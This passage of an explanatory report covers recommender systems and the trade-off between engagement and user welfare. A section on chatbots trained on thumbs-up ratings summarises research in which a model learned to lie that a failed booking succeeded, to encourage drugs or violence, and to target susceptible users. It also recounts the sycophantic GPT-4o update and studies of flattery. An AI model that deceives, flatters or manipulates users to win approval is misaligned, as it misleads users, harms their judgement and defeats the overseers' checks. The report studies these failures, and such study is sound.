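1/(1 − β) − tβᵗ/(1 − βᵗ)

Multiplying this by v and subtracting W × t gives the average utility. The table uses W = 1, v = 3, q = 0.5 and p = 0.75. The last column shows the utility with p and q swapped.

| Items in session | Wanted items | Benefit before cost of time | Utility | Utility with p and q swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
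| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 14.5 |

Utility rises slightly at first, levels off and then falls. According to the theorem, utility can rise and then fall only if p is greater than q and v is more than 2W, so the content must be both valuable and moreish. The average number of wanted items never exceeds three, however long the session, so later items mostly take up the user's time. Users gain 1 unit per visit overall, but the sessions that last nine items or more, about 15 per cent of the total, leave them worse off on average. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform which finds this pattern might help its users limit their use. Removing the content would also remove the benefit of shorter sessions.

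The last column shows what the survey adds to behavioural data. The two feeds produce identical session lengths but are easy to tell apart from the survey answers. If ten-item sessions scored half a star lower than three-item sessions, about 90 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The wording of the question matters here too. If people reported how much they enjoyed a session without allowing for the time it took, their answers would follow the third column, which keeps rising as sessions get longer. The platform would conclude that longer sessions were better, even though the longest ones were harming users.

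The theorem also compares sessions that share the same v, W, p and q, whereas real sessions come from different people at different times. Long sessions may come mostly from people with little else to do, who give up less by staying. Their satisfied answers could then hide a fall in utility among busier people. Comparing each user's long sessions with their own short ones would remove some of the effect of differences between users, although a person's outside option also varies from day to day.

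### Why regretted use is a poor objective

The platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend on it and compare the answer with how much they do spend. Participants in the "Digital Addiction" experiment answered a similar question and said they would ideally use their phones 34 per cent less. In the two-self model, the gap between actual and ideal use is the unwanted part of the session, p/(1 − p). If someone wants two items and consumes five, the gap is three, so p is 3/4. The two wanted items give q = 0.5. Honest answers to this one question would therefore reveal both p and q, but not value.

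Making the gap as small as possible would be a poor goal. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a user who never opens the app has no regretted use, so a platform could eliminate the gap by driving everyone away. A platform so dull that people rarely used it would also have a small gap.

Minimising regret is a mistake even if every user stays on the platform, because better content can be worth some wasted time. In the earlier example where value rises with moreishness, regretted use is lowest at p = 0, where utility is 10. Utility peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55, even though users then consume around 1.2 unwanted items per session.

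Ranking by regretted use also fails to detect the harm done by padded content. Viewers of the padded tutorial wanted every item they watched, so the platform would rate it equal to the concise tutorial, even though the concise one gave viewers twice the utility.

### When the rating is an impulse too

Surveys help only if people think more carefully when they answer than when they click. The method Anwar and colleagues proposed for separating enrichment from temptation depends on this. In the earlier example, a prank clip had an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. If people rated the clip as impulsively as they chose it, its scores from ratings and from choices would both be 6.5, and the method would estimate its enrichment at 6.5. It would estimate the documentary's enrichment at 3.5 instead of 8, and so wrongly rank the clip above the documentary.

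Facebook's surveys have some protection against this because, as Gupta observed, they largely take place outside the immediate reaction to a post. A chatbot's thumbs-up button has much less protection, because someone who has just read that they were right all along can press it before the pleasure fades. The consequences may also be larger, because a company can use these ratings to train the chatbot, which changes the answers themselves as well as their ranking.

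Before any well-known failure had occurred, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training could do. The researchers took a small language model that already behaved safely and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. The training made answers more likely if they earned a thumbs-up and less likely if they earned a thumbs-down.

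In one scenario, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed and the user did not see the error. Users tended to give the chatbot lower ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to give it. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to identify those users from cues in their background and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hardly reflect harm to so few people.

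The researchers then tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and acknowledged that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people give it.

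### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A much milder version of the problem reached the public five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

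OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Their relative weights affect which answers the model learns to give, much as X's weights affect which posts appear in its feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

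This can happen even if no one removes the original signal. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

At a weight of 0.5, the signal looks harmless because the candid answer still scores higher. Above 0.6, training favours flattery. Several changes that each stayed below such a threshold could cross it together, which fits OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

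OpenAI blames the fault partly on training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also suspects that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made matters worse in some cases, and it describes its whole explanation as an early assessment. The episode therefore does not isolate the effect of training on approval, but it is better evidence of how such a fault can get through a company's checks. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those measures had much the same bias as the new training signal, so they were unlikely to expose it.

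Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable numbers, and it went ahead with the release. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Do people prefer flattery that harms them?

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the flattery harmed users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of flattery on people's judgement, using disputes with friends, relatives and others.

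The researchers first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 models from several companies, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

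Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had found them at fault, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. The researchers also varied how warm and human the reply sounded in the first experiment, and whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written it in the second. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight exchanges. The table shows how far the approving replies moved people's answers on a seven-point scale.

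| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

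Participants gave higher ratings to flattering replies, which also made them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that trained its AI on these ratings would get more flattery, and one that relied on return visits probably would too, since participants also said they were more likely to come back after such replies. A warmer or cooler tone did not change how they judged the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

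The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery over ordinary candour. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Few people would enjoy eight rounds of condemnation, even if the advice was good. The researchers included no neutral chatbot, partly because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

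The live chat is also weaker evidence of harm than the imagined disputes, because nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot that persuaded an innocent person to apologise would score well on willingness to make amends. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, but people had little at stake in them. All three experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, and none checked later whether people made up with anyone or regretted the advice.

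### Ratings in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude, using software that summarised them without exposing users' messages. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team searched for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement to the chatbot or let it make a personal decision. In some conversations, for example, Claude wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word.

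Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were below average when users had acted on borrowed judgements or scripts. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

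This is consistent with people rating conversations too highly at first, then lowering their ratings once they experience the results, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not assign conversations at random. People seeking help with a relationship may be more likely to press thumbs-up than people debugging software, whatever the chatbot writes. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings could reflect a genuine and lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case a company that overrode the ratings would be ignoring its users' preferences.

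Asking again later would help to separate these possibilities. A company could contact a random sample of users a week after they asked for advice, and ask what they did and whether they were glad they did it. Many would not reply, and some would have forgotten the conversation, but a fall in ratings over the week would show roughly how much the immediate thumbs-up overstated the benefit.

### What the developers changed

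After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It also said it would treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and still called user feedback critical to its decisions, though it accepted responsibility for interpreting that feedback correctly. It said it aimed to align its models' values with "people's welfare". Its guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

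Other training methods reduce the reliance on approval but don't remove it. Sharma and colleagues report that developers now often train models on artificial examples derived from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

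YouTube has similarly changed how it describes its aim. Its employee Beaupré has said that the company is trying to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, Search Engine Journal reported. Yet YouTube overrules viewers who are satisfied with flat-Earth videos, and OpenAI now has grounds to reject a model that its users like. Staff at both companies have to decide which of their users' favourable answers to disregard.

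## Interface design and user controls

YouTube and OpenAI both had to decide which of their users' favourable answers to disregard. A platform can avoid some of these decisions by leaving its content unchanged and making it easier for users to stop using it, or by letting them say what they want to see.

### Breaks and autoplay

Some platforms let users add reminders to their feeds that suggest taking a break. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as a content item with low moreishness, low value and a high span. Its span is high because a reminder does nothing to satisfy a user's appetite for videos. As with the lectures and prank clips, mixing items averages their parameters, because users decide whether to continue before they see the next item and can respond only to what they expect of the feed on average. Adding breaks therefore lowers the feed's moreishness and value. Autoplay raises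 moreishness because the next video starts before system 2 can intervene.

The earlier feed, with p = 0.9, q = 0.8, v = 3 and W = 1, has sessions of 14 items and a utility of 1. If the platform replaces one item in ten with a break that has p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1, the averages become p = 0.81, v = 2.7 and q = 0.82. Sessions then shorten to 9.8 items and utility rises to 5.2.

These averages make the break look slightly better than it is. The last item a user wants is always a real post, because a break satisfies nobody, and real posts are more moreish than the average item. Counting item by item gives a session of 10.3 items and a utility of 4.7. The averages are exact when all sources have the same span, as the lectures and pranks did. The table uses the item-by-item count and assumes a break takes as long as a post.

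| Share of breaks | Posts seen, moreish feed (p = 0.9) | Utility | Posts seen, mild feed (p = 0.1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 9.3 |
| 25% | 7.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Users get 15 units of benefit from the posts in every row, so the breaks only change how much time they spend. On the moreish feed, breaks save more time than they take until nearly a quarter of the items are breaks. On the mild feed, breaks only waste time, though a real prompt lasts a few seconds, so it would waste much less than in the table.

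### Interface changes as tests

A break barely affects users who still want more, but it lets the others leave. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a platform can therefore use breaks to learn why users stay. If many leave at a break, impulse was probably keeping them on the platform.

Replacing some items with breaks can help a platform distinguish the two feeds that produced identical sessions. Feed A had p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, Feed B had p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, and sessions on both lasted 11 items. If one item in ten becomes a break, users of Feed A see 10.8 posts and leave at 8 per cent of the breaks, while users of Feed B see 6.3 posts and leave at 68 per cent of them.

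The inference depends on an assumption about how a break affects users, which Kleinberg and colleagues say cannot be established from the data alone. If the break screen were irritating enough to put off two-thirds of users, even when they were enjoying themselves, users of Feed A would see 6.2 posts and leave at 69 per cent of breaks. Users of Feed B with a harmless break would behave almost the same way. But the irritating break would cut utility on Feed A from 49 to about 28, while the harmless one would raise utility on Feed B from 1 to 5. A platform that misunderstood the effect of its break screen could badly damage a good feed and conclude that the feed had been bad.

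A platform can use autoplay as a test in the same way. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Suppose autoplay halves the chance that a viewer stops to think after each video, and that q = 0.8 for both kinds. For science videos, p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and sessions lengthen from 5.25 items to 6.5. For gossip, p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and sessions lengthen from 9 items to 14. The test would mislead if people mostly played gossip in the background while cooking, because they would then value the convenience of autoplay more for gossip than for science.

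Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two more signs of moreishness. One is that more users choose to add breaks to their feeds as the platform optimises for engagement. The other is that a type of content gets much of its traffic from posts embedded on other sites, where people come across it without deciding to visit the platform. The second sign seems weaker, since people also share useful posts, such as flood warnings, on other sites.

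### How many options to offer

With autoplay off, YouTube shows viewers a set of suggested videos and waits for them to choose. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to a menu of d options. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but a thumbnail or headline can tempt it again. If any option appeals to system 1, the user takes it at once. Otherwise system 2 picks the most valuable option, or leaves if none is good enough. If each option tempts the user with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

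1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

More options give system 2 a better choice but make system 2 less likely to be the one choosing. The table shows an example in which each option is worth 1 or 4 with equal probability, p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and W = 1.

| Options | Chance that at least one tempts | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
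| 14 | 77% | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 79% | user stays away | 0 |

The menu that is best for the user has three options, while a platform that maximised session length would offer 14. In the paper's own calculations, too, the menu that maximises engagement tends to be longer than the one that is best for the user.

Choosing the number of options by engagement can also give users too few. In the paper's counterexample, the user wants exactly one item, each option is worth 1.011 or 1.05, W is 1, and an option tempts system 1 only 1 per cent of the time. With one option, the user accepts whatever the platform offers. With two, the risk of getting drawn in afterwards is slightly higher, so system 2 accepts only an item worth 1.05 and leaves if there isn't one. The average session falls from 1.01 items to 0.77, but utility rises from 0.020 to 0.022. The gain is tiny and depends on carefully chosen numbers,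 but it shows that a platform should not always offer fewer options than the number that maximises engagement in its tests.

### A system that learns when to suggest a break

Users normally have to set up break reminders themselves. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* proposes that the platform learn how often to suggest them to each user. Its model borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. The user's rate of turning to the platform, λ, plays the part of the predators, and the user's interest, z, plays the part of the prey. If b is the share of visits that the platform answers with a break, then

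change in λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − b)

change in z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − b)

Good recommendations bring the user back more often (β), and without them the habit of visiting fades (α). Consumption wears interest down (δ), and interest recovers by itself (γ). In the long run the rate of visiting settles at

λ = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − b) × [1 − (α/β)/(1 − b)]

which is highest when b = 1 − 2α/β. If β is less than twice α, the best number of breaks is zero.

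Suppose that γ/δ is 10 visits a day and α/β is 0.25. Without breaks, the user visits 7.5 times a day. If the platform shows a break on half of all visits, the visit rate λ rises to 10 a day. But only half of those visits deliver an item, so the user consumes 5 items a day, down from 7.5. These equations imply that breaks always reduce long-run consumption, even when they increase visits.

To apply the model, the platform tries a few break frequencies on small groups and trains a program to predict how often each user would visit at each frequency. It then fits the curve above to these predictions and uses the frequency at its peak. The researchers tested this on simulated users built from a million MovieLens film ratings, with trial frequencies of 5, 10 and 15 per cent. The method increased engagement by 5.98 per cent over never suggesting a break, and by 2.05 per cent over using whichever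 trial frequency looked best for each user. It also beat a simple rule that suggested a break once use passed a threshold, by 5.74 per cent, even though the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, the simple rule did harm.

The test used only simulated users, who followed a version of the model that the method assumes. Its goal was engagement, which the paper assumes is closely tied to long-term well-being. A platform using the method would therefore suggest breaks only to users who would return more often as a result. But in the two-self model, a break can help someone because they leave and do something else.

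The self-set time limits in the "Digital Addiction" experiment reduced real people's use, so they are better evidence that interruptions can work. But most of those participants could not override their limits immediately, whereas people can dismiss a break prompt with one tap, so the prompt's effect could be much smaller.

### Users who steer the algorithm

Many people know that the platform is learning from them and change their behaviour to influence what it shows them, a possibility this report has so far left out. A jazz fan who also enjoys pop may skip a pop song she would have liked because she fears that the service will then play her only pop.

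Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata modelled users of this kind. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) explains that they call such users strategic, as opposed to myopic users, who take the best option at each step. Strategic users tend to exaggerate what distinguishes them from people with other tastes, and Shirali cites empirical support for this from Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata's study and one other. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) describes the earlier model as focusing on unfair equilibria. The jazz fan's position suggests how unfairness could arise, since she has to give up songs she likes to get a good feed, while a pop fan can get one by playing what she likes.

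Strategic behaviour also undermines the revealed-preference assumption, even when users have perfect self-control. The jazz fan skips a song to influence which songs the platform plays later, so the platform would be wrong to treat the skip as her opinion of that song.

### How much foresight steering requires

Shirali asks whether people with inconsistent preferences can steer an algorithm that optimises only for engagement. In most models of this kind, the platform commits to a strategy and users respond. Shirali reverses the order. Users first commit to how often they will accept each kind of content. The algorithm learns these habits from its data and then chooses the recommendations that maximise engagement. Committing first should give users an advantage.

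System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the user then stays. In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 5 units to her each time and keeps her listening for 20 minutes, while the singer is worth 4 and keeps her for 30. If she accepts both, the algorithm will play the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, she has to accept the singer less than two-thirds (20/30) of the time.

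If enough listeners share her preference for calm music, the algorithm starts with it and she doesn't need to act. Otherwise it starts with the singer, and she must refuse to get calm music. Listeners who like the singer best never refuse, so a single refusal reveals her preference and the algorithm plays her calm music from then on. By refusing, she gives up 4 units once and gains 1 unit each time afterwards.

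Whether this seems worthwhile depends on how heavily she discounts the future. Let γ now be the weight she gives to each interaction relative to the one before. Accepting the singer every time is worth 4/(1 − γ) to her, and refusing once is worth 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many interactions ahead she considers. If r is the value of the content she prefers and s the value of the tempting content, she will steer the algorithm only if

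horizon > r/(r − s)

which is 5 here. With a shorter horizon she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has in effect steered her. Over 100 interactions she would get 400 units instead of 495.

Shirali then adds a button that users can press to signal that they don't want an item, though each press leaves them slightly worse off. She can use it to show the algorithm what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer outright. She can accept the singer just under two-thirds of the time and press the button every time the singer comes up. If she loses 0.2 units per press, she now loses about 4/3 + 0.2 = 1.5 units in her first step instead of 4, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 2.5.

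| Value of tempting content (preferred content = 5) | Horizon needed | Horizon needed with button | Loss per interaction if she gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 50 | 19 | 0.1 |

The table also shows that users need the most foresight to steer when they have the least to gain each time. The burden is therefore less worrying than the longest horizons suggest, though small losses add up over thousands of interactions.

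The button works only if the user is also prepared to refuse the singer a third of the time. Otherwise the algorithm would learn what she wanted and keep playing the singer anyway. An altruistic platform that treated the button as evidence of her welfare could act on a single press, without threats. If it relied on listening time instead, she would have to bargain with it as if it were greedy.

The game assumes that users know how much each kind of content benefits them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. It also assumes that system 2 fully controls whether they accept a recommendation. People who open an app and start the first video out of habit can't carry out the strategy, however far ahead they plan.

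### Steering by groups

Recommenders usually predict one person's tastes from those of similar people, so users can affect one another's feeds. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of platforms with such recommenders and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Some do this in protest, by promoting creators they think the algorithm suppresses.

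In the paper's model, a platform can't learn everyone's rating of everything, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of ratings. A pattern's strength is its singular value. Suppose 100 people each give a popular book a rating of 1, and 16 others each give a niche book a rating of 1. The two patterns have strengths of √100 = 10 and √16 = 4. If the platform keeps only patterns stronger than 5, it learns nothing about the niche readers and recommends the popular book to everyone.

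Suppose 25 fans of the popular book also give the niche book 0.8. The weaker pattern rises to about 5.2, so the platform keeps it and starts recommending the niche book to the 16 people who want it. The 25 fans still get the popular book because they rated it higher. If they had given the niche book only 0.7, the pattern would have stayed just below 5 and the platform would have dropped it. If they had given it more than 1, the platform would have wrongly treated them as niche readers.

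Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, collective action improves some people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse. It also benefits a platform that measures success by engagement, even if the participants intend it as a protest. But the welfare measure counts only the value of what the platform recommends, and leaves out the time that helpers spend on books they don't care about.

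The researchers also simulated a campaign using Goodreads records of young-adult books. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then retrained it on altered records in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had each added one of ten niche titles. These readers also added older books by one, three or seven of the niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers. The mechanism also works for anyone who can coordinate enough accounts, and the researchers note that their model could be used to study bots and organised negative reviews. A well-meaning platform would do better to look for neglected tastes itself, for instance by showing niche items to more people for a while, as PEAR does.

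### Asking in plain language

Skipping songs and inflating ratings are roundabout ways to tell a platform something that a user could say in a sentence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, developed a way for an ordinary recommender to act on such sentences. Someone might write "Never recommend me war movies", or ask for no political content after 8 p.m. The system adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

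score = usual score + w × predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request

A large language model could judge how well each item fits a request, but it would have to judge millions or billions of items. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model make 220,000 such judgements about films, then trained a much faster system to imitate those judgements. The system turns every film into a list of numbers in advance, turns each new request into another list, and multiplies the two lists together to predict satisfaction. The request can therefore affect which items the system considers, as well as their order.

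In one test, a language model simulated a user trying to make one person's film recommendations resemble another's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap between the two sets. Adding written requests closed 30 to 45 per cent of what remained.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and written requests, in an order that varied between participants. They rated both versions on seven-point scales.

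| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested". One participant found she did not want "exactly what I want" and began making her requests deliberately vague.

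This is encouraging for a small study of film enthusiasts, some recruited through the researchers' personal connections. But participants rated their satisfaction with a list of films without having to watch any of them. The person who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* would presumably have rated that recommendation highly too. The study also set w at 0.995, so the requests almost completely overrode the usual score. It therefore shows little about how a platform should balance what people ask for against what they do.

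A company would have to choose that balance, probably through A/B tests, as it does its other weights. If the tests reward long sessions, a request such as "nothing that will keep me up" would probably get very little weight. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the balance themselves, which would avoid this problem for those who did.

### Controls that few people use

The usual objection to all these tools is that most people ignore them. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely use existing controls, that the controls often don't work when used, and that many people still feel they have little say over their feeds. A platform that offers controls but leaves the default feed unchanged also makes its users responsible for correcting the platform's mistakes. The people who most need to make those corrections may be the least able to, since Shirali's short-sighted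 users never find steering worth the trouble.

Low use of controls is weak evidence that people are content, however, because it is sensible to give up on a button that does nothing. In the "Digital Addiction" experiment, where the limits worked and surveys guided people through setting them, most of those offered the feature used it. A platform that took unchanged settings as approval of its feed would again be assuming that behaviour reveals preferences.

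The default feed matters more than the controls for most people, but the controls can help improve it. If many of the users who write requests ask for fewer prank clips late at night, the platform has reason to suspect that some of the users who don't write requests would prefer that too. Since the people who write requests may be unusual, the platform could show fewer of these clips late at night to a random sample of people who have never changed a setting, and ask them a week later whether they want the old feed back. This would show whether other users share the preference without requiring them to find the settings page.

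## What welfare objectives cost in engagement

A platform that shows fewer prank clips late at night will probably lose some viewing time, and its managers will want to know how much. A useful answer includes how far engagement falls, over what period, and how much better off users are by some stated measure. Few experiments provide all three for the same feed.

### The engagement–welfare frontier

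Each feed the platform could offer can be plotted on a graph, with engagement on the horizontal axis and user welfare on the vertical axis. Some feeds yield less of both than another available feed. The rest form the frontier, where the platform can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

In the earlier example where value rises with moreishness (v = 3 + p, q = 0.8 and W = 1), the frontier runs from the best feed for the user to the most engaging one.

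| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.94 | 19.7 | 0 |

The curve is nearly flat at the welfare end and steep at the engagement end. If a platform at the most engaging point shortened its sessions from 19.7 items to 14, users would gain about 1 unit of welfare for each item removed. If it shortened them from 7.3 items to 6.2, users would gain only a third of a unit per item. Giving up a little engagement therefore helps users much more on a platform that has pushed engagement to the limit than on one that already serves them fairly well.

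A platform may also start below the frontier. At p = 0 in this example, slightly more moreish content would increase both engagement and welfare. If an experiment finds that a new feed improves both, the old feed was below the frontier, and the platform may still face a trade-off once it reaches the frontier.

Researchers who study real platforms have to use survey answers, what people would pay, or political attitudes in place of utility, and these measures don't always agree.

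### What chronological feeds cost

The oldest alternative to ranking by engagement is to show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Companies have tested such feeds many times, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the public results.

| Test | Change in engagement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, in an internal document of 2018 | time spent −3% | after 10 days, and still falling |
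| Facebook, 2020 | time spent −20% | average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | time spent −10% | average over three months |
| Twitter | tweets seen per day −38% | users kept on the old feed from 2016 |

The two tests from 2020 come from a 2023 study in which Guess and colleagues tested whether feed algorithms affected people's attitudes during the American election campaign. The chronological feeds had no significant effect on political polarisation, but they increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram.

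Those last figures are for chronological feeds, and a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a welfare objective because it ignores what people value as well as what they click. The companies' ordinary feeds also filter out low-quality content, so switching to a chronological feed can remove some of that protection along with the engagement predictions. Most of the chronological feeds in these tests kept some filters, which makes it hard to say what caused the loss of engagement.

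People may spend 20 per cent less time on a platform because they have stopped watching things they didn't want, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that their welfare has fallen.

### What a gain in engagement leaves open at Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, faced this ambiguity when they estimated how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. They used 35 days of records from about two million American users, who had roughly 7,000 films and shows to choose from. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches something on a given day. In their model, each title has a score for each user:

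score = match with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

In the model, the user picks the title with the highest score or watches nothing. In simulations, engagement would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix replaced its recommender with random recommendations, by 12 per cent if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4 per cent if it used a basic version of a method common a decade ago.

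These losses are simulated, since Netflix did not switch its users to the simpler systems. However, the researchers checked the model against a real experiment, in which they made some kinds of title more prominent for about a million users in each of eight groups. The predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

So the estimates of engagement have decent support, but Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what the recommendations do for users, because the bonus in the formula can be the same for a recommendation a user will be glad of and one she will regret. Suppose a recommendation with a bonus of 1.2 raises a user's chance of watching a certain film from 4.7 to 14.2 per cent. The bonus is 1.2 whether she had never heard of the film and will love it, or a lurid picture on the homepage draws her into watching something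 she will regret.

Accurate targeting doesn't settle whether recommendations serve users' welfare either. A typical recommended title is more likely to be watched by the people who receive the recommendation than by average users who don't. The researchers attribute 6.8 per cent of this difference to merely displaying the title, 51.3 per cent to the recommender picking people who were already more likely to watch, and 41.9 per cent to those people responding more strongly to the recommendation. We would expect this result whether the system predicts what each person will enjoy or what each person can't resist.

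Five of the six researchers were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefit to users. They think higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but they can't use prices to work out what a title is worth to subscribers, because watching another title costs them no extra money.

Shopping sites have an advantage in measuring welfare because a purchase shows what someone was willing to pay at the time. In a large field experiment cited by Uğurel and Yabe, Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings gave shoppers substantial, though uneven, gains over a list of bestsellers. But a purchase is evidence of welfare only if the shopper wasn't buying on impulse.

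### Asking Twitter's users about both feeds

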